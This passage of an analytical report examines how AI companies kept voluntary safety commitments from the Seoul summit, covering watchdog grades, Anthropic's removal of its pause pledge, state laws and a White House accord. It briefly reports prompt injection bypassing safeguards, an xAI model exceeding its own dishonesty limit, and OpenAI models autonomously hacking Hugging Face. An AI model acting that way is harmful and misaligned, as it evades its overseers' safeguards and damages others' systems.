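These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Bengio and colleagues say the gaps in the evidence include how far companies keep their voluntary commitments and how they build their frameworks into the rest of their risk management. The Future of Life Institute's grades hinted at a loose connection between companies' safety documents and their practice, but the grades also depended heavily on what companies had disclosed.

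### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a mandate from governments at Bletchley, is the nearest thing to an official international assessment. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition under Bengio, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report synthesises existing research and makes no policy recommendations.

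Bengio and colleagues concluded in their November 2025 update, three months before the Delhi summit, that the overall effectiveness of current safety measures "remains uncertain". Their main reason was a shortage of shared measures and methods for judging how well safeguards perform in the real world. One company may call a filter effective after trying a hundred simple attacks on it, and another after a month of attacks by specialists. Without a common test, an outsider can't compare the two claims.

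The update also cites research which found that even leading firms with safety frameworks often lacked a system for connecting actual incidents to their safety documents. An incident is one of the few chances to compare a framework with what happens in practice. A company that doesn't make the comparison may never learn that it set a threshold too high, and a later auditor would find little to examine.

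Even a company that followed its framework faithfully and passed an audit could have a model that a determined attacker could misuse. One common attack, prompt injection, uses specially designed inputs to get around a model's safeguards. According to developers' own figures, which the update reproduces, attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

In the full report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks "remain limited" because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standardised external audits exist.

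Only the first of these reasons will go away by itself. Anthropic's framework was already more than two years old by then, and outsiders still had no access to the company's records. Companies would have to agree to more disclosure or regular audits, or governments would have to require them.

The update contains some evidence that frameworks influenced what companies did. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. A company would have done much less if its framework were only for show, because the safeguards cost money and a developer gains little by inventing a reason to need them. Still, the evidence comes from the developers' own reports, and each company went ahead with its model, so nobody outside has seen the stopping rule tested.

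The report is not entirely independent of the watchdogs' verdicts. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who helped grade the frameworks, was a chapter lead, and Rishi Bommasani, who worked on the study of the White House promises, belonged to the writing group. The report agrees with SaferAI that the frameworks lack quantitative risk limits, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and several other signatories were also among the industry reviewers, although the writers had full discretion over the content.

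### How Paris handled the Seoul promises

The Paris summit was an obvious occasion for governments to check on the companies, which had promised to publish frameworks by then. But France's programme included no follow-up from them, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary that RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published soon afterwards.

RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that some presentations of the frameworks did take place, but in hotels around the city, at events that participating organisations had hastily arranged themselves. It adds that one of the original aims of the summits was to let companies present their frameworks and improve them. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, in the newsletter Transformer, says that Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises and "ignored them entirely".

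All three pieces are by critics who wanted the summit to focus on severe risks. France had chosen a broader subject and a much longer guest list, with about 100 countries taking part, and the Seoul text did not require the next host to review anything. A French official could fairly say that anyone could read the frameworks.

But embarrassment is about the only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, and a host government is in an unusually good position to cause it. France could have invited all twenty signatories to present their frameworks in the main hall, where the absences would have been easy to notice. This would have shown only whether companies had published their frameworks, the easiest of the five questions, but it would have taken almost no effort.

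Governments also knew how to arrange monitoring for a voluntary code. Three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD launched the Hiroshima questionnaire, which the G7 had requested for that purpose. The Midas Project launched its tracker of the Seoul promises on the summit's opening day, but no government had asked for it.

### Whether a host government reviewed compliance

In July 2025 a parliamentarian in Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, asked the technology secretary what assessment he had made of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was in continuing discussions with developers, including Google DeepMind. The exchange is in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

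Clark was asked how Google had handled one model, but she gave no assessment. She instead welcomed Google's recently published framework and its plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. She did not say in her reply when the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google disclosed the timing the following month.

Another question that day was about what the government was doing to help ensure that every signatory kept its promises. The answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was again that discussions were continuing.

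British officials may well know more than they publish. The Seoul text encourages companies to share confidential details with their home governments, and the officials' own institute, which has tested dozens of models, must have learned something about how developers work. But the institute tests by invitation, and a company it publicly accused of breaking a promise might withhold its next model, so the government has a reason to keep any criticism private. That criticism might improve the company's conduct, but the public still wouldn't learn whether the company had kept its promise.

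After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a UK parliamentary committee wrote to the government to ask how confident it was that developers were testing their models robustly enough before release. The letter is on Parliament's website. A published compliance review would have given the committee at least part of an answer.

It is less certain whether the governments of South Korea, France and India reviewed how well companies kept their commitments. Bengio and colleagues mention no review by a host government in their discussion of how well companies follow through on voluntary commitments, citing instead research on an earlier set of promises. Their panel includes advisers from all three countries, so they would probably have heard of a prominent review. This evidence is indirect, and they could have missed a review that was written in Korean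 or had a small circulation.

### The New Delhi commitments

In Delhi, governments obtained new promises from companies on different subjects. On 19 February 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a voluntary agreement between global and Indian developers.

The agreement contains two commitments. First, companies will publish statistics on how people use their AI systems, drawn from anonymised and aggregated data, to help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. They may do this directly or through international collaborations, according to Kumar's *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026). Second, companies will improve how they evaluate AI systems in different languages and cultures, especially in the Global South. In the transcript that accompanies Digital Watch's *Announcement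 of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw counts up to four commitments, but the last two restate the second.

*The Big Picture* (2026), a summary of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, has the fullest list of signatories. It includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, along with four Indian developers, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. One name may be missing, since Anthropic is listed twice and Vaishnaw called twelve leaders to the stage. All seven global companies had signed in Seoul and are among the twelve that METR credits with a safety framework. The list includes none of the eight Seoul signatories that METR does not credit with one.

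The Asia Group also says that companies are to publish their usage statistics by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, and are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima questionnaire. That would give the new promises a regular reporting channel, which the Seoul commitments never had. It would still be self-reporting, with the weaknesses that Brookings and the OECD found, and Vaishnaw's announcement mentioned no monitor or penalty.

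| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Use of AI in the economy, and performance across languages |
| What companies publish | A safety framework | Aggregated statistics on usage |
| Rule for stopping | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | None |
| Deadline | The Paris summit | The Geneva summit, for the statistics |
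| Reporting channel | None specified | Existing ones, such as the Hiroshima questionnaire |
| Known signatories | 16, later 20 | At least 11, of which 7 also signed in Seoul |

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called the new commitments a "retreat" from those made in Seoul. Its *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* also noted that the declaration governments endorsed in Delhi did not mention frontier AI. The declaration therefore could not have reported on whether companies had kept their promises about frontier models. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were missing from the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead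 to binding international agreements.

"Retreat" fairly describes what governments asked for, though the new agreement did not cancel the old one. IAPS accepts that the Seoul commitments had limited practical effect, since several signatories had still not published frameworks and companies had been uneven about transparency and external evaluation. A host that wanted to build on Seoul could have started with those failures. India's government was aware of the general problem, since Vaishnaw described the world's risk management frameworks as "still immature", with "significant evidence gaps", in a foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

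Outsiders will find the New Delhi promise on multilingual performance much easier to check than the one on usage statistics. Anyone with access to a model can ask it the same questions in English and Telugu and compare the answers. Usage statistics come from a company's private logs, so nobody else can reproduce them or see what the company left out. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the multilingual commitment clear, although it isn't binding.

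The language commitment could also help with severe risks, if companies choose to apply it to them. The Frontier Model Forum, which includes several signatories, points out that tests for dangerous biological and cyber abilities are concentrated in English, while attackers can translate a forbidden request into a language in which the model has had little safety training. A company that tested only in English might honestly report that its safeguards worked and still be wrong. But most current multilingual tests cover harms such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety, and a company could keep the New Delhi promise by running only those.

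## What the verdicts imply for voluntary commitments

Governments have kept asking AI companies for voluntary promises, even though eight of the twenty Seoul signatories were missing from METR's list at the end of 2025 and outsiders could not check whether the other twelve followed their frameworks. The case for voluntary commitments rests on three premises: that companies will compete on safety once the public can compare their promises, that their experiments will show lawmakers which practices to require, and that companies in many countries can make the same promise at once, without waiting for governments to agree on a treaty.

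Wang and colleagues are mostly critical of the White House promises, but they accept part of this case. A company with no legal duty can try several ways of reaching a goal and doesn't have to pick the one that best protects it from regulators.

### Whether publicity made companies compete

Anthropic based its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, partly on the first premise. In a review of how the policy had worked, Anthropic (2026) writes that in 2023 it hoped other companies would introduce similar policies in a "race to the top", and that these policies would become industry standards or inform laws. It also hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition for launching a model.

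Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and the number of companies with one grew from three at the time of the Seoul summit to twelve by March 2025. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. It activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, and says some other companies have since built similar classifiers.

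But the number of companies with a framework then stayed at twelve until at least December 2025. If competition for a good reputation had driven the growth, at least one of the other eight would probably have followed in those nine months, when anyone could compare them with their rivals. The summit deadline explains the pattern better. That still counts in favour of voluntary commitments, but suggests they work more through deadlines and public occasions than through rivalry.

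### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Companies that already had frameworks later weakened them, and this is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the premise. Anthropic's earlier policy tied each new level of capability to a stricter set of safeguards, and the company had committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. On 24 February 2026, a few days after the Delhi summit, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which does not include the commitment to pause.

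In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe several other changes. Anthropic used to present all its safeguards as things it would do itself, but it now separates a fairly modest set of these from recommendations for the whole industry. Protecting model weights against theft by state-level hackers is now one of the recommendations. The company has not lowered any safeguard already in place, so it has weakened only its promises about future models.

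One of the three reasons Anthropic gives is that the thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

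Another reason is that governments moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth, when Anthropic had expected them to act as the dangers became clearer. The last reason is that a single company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company says it could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

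Williams and Freund report a further justification for removing the pause requirement. A company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it, so removing the requirement makes an honest assessment easier.

Anthropic's old promise was also weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. The first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", but from the second version on, it was allowed whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the day of the release, defends the revision partly by pointing to this exception, though it concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding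 itself. Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct that impression.

The footnote makes Anthropic look more like Google, whose conditional wording the Midas Project had criticised. Anthropic could have left its written promise to pause in place and invoked the exception when it needed to. Williams and Freund compare this option with pausing as promised and with openly dropping the promise and explaining why. They disliked the revision at first but concluded that openness was the best of the three options, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

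Their argument is persuasive about honesty but less persuasive about safety. As they acknowledge, a company that broke a promise to pause would attract far more scrutiny than one that published a report admitting an unacceptable risk and released the model anyway. A real pause would also have been a warning that governments could believe, because it would have cost the company money.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months. The reports also cover models used only by its own staff if they pose significant extra risk. In ordinary times, the reports may help outsiders more than the old promise did, but Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. An outside expert must review a report only if it concerns a very capable model and Anthropic has redacted it significantly. However,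 a third party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

The revision may not have broken Anthropic's Seoul commitments. Paragraph IV requires a stopping rule, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the modest commitments that remain. But the opening statement lets a company change its approach if it publicly explains why, and Anthropic published a long explanation. On that reading, the Seoul text entitles the public only to an explanation, not a pause.

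The episode suggests that publicity gets companies to adopt safeguards that burden them little, but not ones that threaten their business. Suppose that Tarnbrook, the invented company, can gain some goodwill by publishing a framework, adding classifiers or pausing for six months. The framework takes a few employees a few weeks, and the classifiers slow its service slightly, but the pause could drive away most of its customers. The goodwill may justify the first two measures but hardly the pause. Anthropic's experience fits this, because it found its 2025 safeguards manageable and gave up the promise that could have stopped its work.

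### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute reported in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, released in July, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. The index covers nine companies. Mistral is new to the index, and the table compares the other eight companies' grades with those from Winter 2025.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety frameworks, Summer 2026 |
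|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Not graded | F |

One of the seven reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the grade for Anthropic's framework went up. Reviewers liked the framework's detail, its dedicated risk officer and its provisions for outside review. The small rise may mean little, since the panel had changed slightly and each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence. Still, a company can improve its average grade while removing the promise that matters most, so the reviewers' comments are more useful here than the letter grades.

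The reviewers may overstate how much Anthropic's decision caused the others. SaferAI had recorded clauses about competitors in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks in 2025, before Anthropic's revision. Competition probably pushed all these companies in the same direction. But Anthropic's example could make later retreats easier, as Williams and Freund feared.

The index also shows that signing in Seoul guaranteed very little. The signatories xAI and Mistral scored 0.65 and 0.33 on a scale that runs to 4.3, below the 0.87 of Alibaba Cloud, which never signed. Five signatories in the index have a framework. Two years after the summit, the institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's entry relies on the company's own answer to a survey.

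The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios noted. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. These are reasonable grounds for questioning a D or an F, but weaker grounds for doubting the finding about pauses, because readers can compare the old and new versions of the frameworks.

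By the summer, the companies were saying that they would not stop alone. The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Their support depended on several well-resourced companies, including some in the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that each could verify. A pause on those terms would need an agreement that can be enforced or at least checked, which the voluntary-commitment model does not provide.

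### Whether practice prepared the ground for law

The second premise has better support. Anthropic says the principles behind its policy helped inform laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. The company has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund agree that company frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. Lawmakers also now require the kind of document that a few companies invented in 2023.

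The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The code of practice is not binding, but a company can follow it to show that it is meeting those duties until European technical standards arrive, in August 2027 or later. Signatories agree to set up a safety framework, tell regulators how they intend each model to behave, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign but still has to meet the act's requirements in some other way.

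California's SB 53 relies on company frameworks more directly, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million. The act also requires companies to report a "critical safety incident", such as a death caused by loss of control over a model, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025 although the model exceeded the dishonesty limit in the company's own framework. A published explanation may have been enough to satisfy the Seoul commitments, but if xAI did the same thing today, California could ask whether it had broken the law.

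SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that lawyers suing OpenAI over its models' hacking of Hugging Face relied on the act in September to argue that the models' autonomy was no defence. States have continued to pass AI laws despite attempts by members of Congress to override them. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute described these state laws as in force or due to take effect.

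These laws do not prove that the Seoul summit was necessary, since lawmakers could have copied the three frameworks that existed before it. The summit probably contributed by making such frameworks normal, because it is easier to require something of every large developer when twelve companies already do it.

A more serious objection is that a law of this kind has the same weaknesses as the documents it enforces. California can fine a company for breaking its own rule, but the company still chooses most of the rule's content. That gives its lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may". xAI's numerical limit made its breach visible, so another company might publish no numbers.

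Anthropic has partly avoided this problem by writing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The company can then set ambitious goals in the voluntary policy without risking a fine if it misses them. But the promises the public knows best may end up in that policy, which nobody enforces.

The small fine is another weakness. In late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of that. A court finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt the company much more than the fine, particularly if people it had harmed were already suing.

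Supporters of these laws can also answer that lawmakers can strengthen them later. Once companies must publish a framework and report incidents, a legislature can add a minimum standard or an audit, as Illinois has done. Those requirements would have been much harder to write in 2023, when nobody knew what a safety framework should look like.

### Whether the promises crossed borders

In Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to the same text on the same day. Governments have no comparable agreement, and in Paris the United States and Britain refused to sign even a non-binding statement.

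Companies signed the commitments more readily than they carried them out. Six signatories still had no framework in December 2025. Five of those were based outside the United States, three of them in China. The problem is not confined to one region, since the Future of Life Institute gave failing overall grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe.

The promise may also mean something different in China. The institute explains that Chinese companies respond mainly to binding national rules, which can carry fines of up to 5% of turnover. They also pay attention to draft regulations and nominally voluntary technical standards, because regulators use those standards to judge whether a company has obeyed the law. A Chinese company that ignores a promise made at a foreign summit risks much less than one that ignores a draft from its own regulator. But no binding Chinese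 rule yet deals explicitly with frontier risks, so domestic law does not make up for the missing frameworks.

A company's silence also does not prove that its leaders are indifferent to safety. Zhipu still has no published framework, but its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Nobody in the corporate leadership of the other eight companies in the index signed it.

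Besides seeking voluntary promises or treaties, governments can regulate AI companies through their own laws. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market wherever the developer is based, so they cover Meta and OpenAI as well as Mistral. California has similar leverage over the companies that build there. A law in one large market doesn't depend on a company's continued goodwill, but it covers fewer companies than a global promise could and does little about a developer that stays out of that market.

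### What critics and governments concluded

The people who graded the companies mostly agree about what went wrong but differ on the remedy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that the credibility of AI safety "can no longer rest on self-governance". They want external verification and a minimum standard for every company. They also want companies to restore their promises to pause, without making them conditional on what competitors do. This last demand is slightly at odds with the call for a minimum standard, because the case for a legal minimum is that companies won't keep expensive promises on their own.

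Wang and colleagues would keep voluntary commitments but design them better. They make three recommendations:

- Commitments should be precise about the goal and about what evidence would show that a company had met it.
- They should fit the companies that sign. A company that mostly doesn't develop models, for example, has less reason to promise better protection for model weights.
- They should allow public verification, for instance through a report six months later on what each company did for each commitment.

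The Seoul text does poorly on all three. It is fairly precise about the stopping rule but never defines "severe" risk. It has a chip designer such as Nvidia make the same promises as OpenAI. Its transparency clauses ask companies to explain what they do but do not require them to report on each promise by a set date. A six-month report would have been due in November 2024, in time for governments to press companies that had fallen behind before the Paris summit. Such a report would not have helped much with the promise to pause, because companies gave that up for reasons that better drafting does not remove.

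Amnesty International went further after the Delhi summit, arguing that voluntary pledges and industry standards are no substitute for enforceable rules that prevent abuses and give victims a remedy, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*. Amnesty was mainly concerned with predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare systems, and JURIST does not report that Amnesty relied on any verdict about the Seoul signatories. Its argument is about rights. If an algorithm wrongly denies someone a benefit, that person needs a court or an official who can reverse the decision, which a company's promise does not provide.

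Several governments acted as if they had drawn the opposite conclusion. India obtained new voluntary commitments in Delhi on other subjects. The US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). President Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier congressional report obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", Duball reports.

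Johnson has a point about speed, since a law written around the chatbots of 2023 would have missed much of what AI agents now do. SB 53 shows one way around this. It requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company update that framework as its models change.

### The White House Accord

The US government's latest set of voluntary commitments fixes one defect in the Seoul text. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). All six had signed in Seoul and have published frameworks. The White House has since listed SpaceX in place of xAI.

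In the one-page accord, the companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to keep models from breaking into computer systems. They also agree to outside evaluation and to oversight by an independent board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but his administration announced no means of enforcing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, as Basu notes, so it does not rule out stronger measures.

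The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post.

| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to keep watch on model safety | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
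| Publish a plan and schedule for its technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

The auditor is the most important item because the Seoul commitments required no outside check. The dates also make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. Wang and colleagues asked for commitments with a clear test of completion, and whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31 is a very clear test.

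Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and then receive no findings for a year. None of the milestones requires it to publish the findings. The company also hires the auditor, who has a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. Financial auditing has the same problem, though laws and regulators limit it to some extent.

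The accord's reported terms also omit the most distinctive part of the Seoul text, a threshold at which a company must stop. An auditor could therefore confirm that every control works as described without asking whether the company should have built the model. The omission is convenient for companies that have weakened their commitments to pause.

Critics saw the accord as another way of avoiding regulation. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. A supporter could answer that Congress was not going to pass a law that autumn, so without a voluntary audit there would be no federal audit. That is a good reason to welcome the auditors, but a weaker reason to oppose legislation, as the president also does.

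### Whether the verdicts influenced anyone

Companies and governments have often acted after a critical verdict, but that does not show they acted because of it. An institution's citation of a verdict, or its statement that it used one, would be better evidence.

Others have drawn on this work in a few cases, nearly all involving organisations that also judge companies. The Future of Life Institute based the framework section of its Summer 2026 index on SaferAI's criteria and used evidence that SaferAI supplied. The institute's own reviewers did the grading, but when it and SaferAI agree about a company's framework, their agreement should not count as two separate findings. The ITU repeated the Midas Project's counts, and Bengio and colleagues cited research on the White House promises, so the verdicts did reach people who advise governments.

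There is less evidence that the companies have been influenced. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and noted that more than half now take part. But Tegmark is not neutral, and participation has not grown lately. Five of eight companies answered the survey for the Winter 2025 edition and five of nine for the Summer 2026 edition, when xAI did not respond for the first time since the index began.

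Anthropic did not mention any watchdog in its account of its February revision. It put three more versions of its policy into effect by 26 May. The institute, which collected evidence until 3 June, was still asking Anthropic to restore the pause.

Meta's case is more hopeful for the watchdogs, but ambiguous. In 2025 its framework did not address loss of control. By June 2026 Meta had added provisions on it, and the institute raised the company's grade. Meta may have been responding to criticism, but the reviewers noticed that the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership, which would explain the new provisions equally well.

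A policy can match a study's recommendations without having been influenced by them. Wang and colleagues observe that another set of White House commitments, on sexual images made without consent, follows some of their recommendations, but companies made those commitments in 2024, before the study appeared.

Events probably did more than grades to bring about the accord of September 2026. Basu presents it as a response to a run of alarming safety failures, and Duball traces the latest push for safety to the Hugging Face hack. Neither mentions a tracker or an index. In California and Europe, the documented influence came from the companies' frameworks rather than from verdicts on them.

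The watchdogs may have had more effect than this record shows. A company that rewrote a clause because of a bad grade would have little reason to admit it, and an official who had read SaferAI's study might never cite it. Companies could make the watchdogs' effect easier to judge by stating which criticisms they were responding to whenever they change a framework. They already promised in Seoul to explain publicly why they change their approach.
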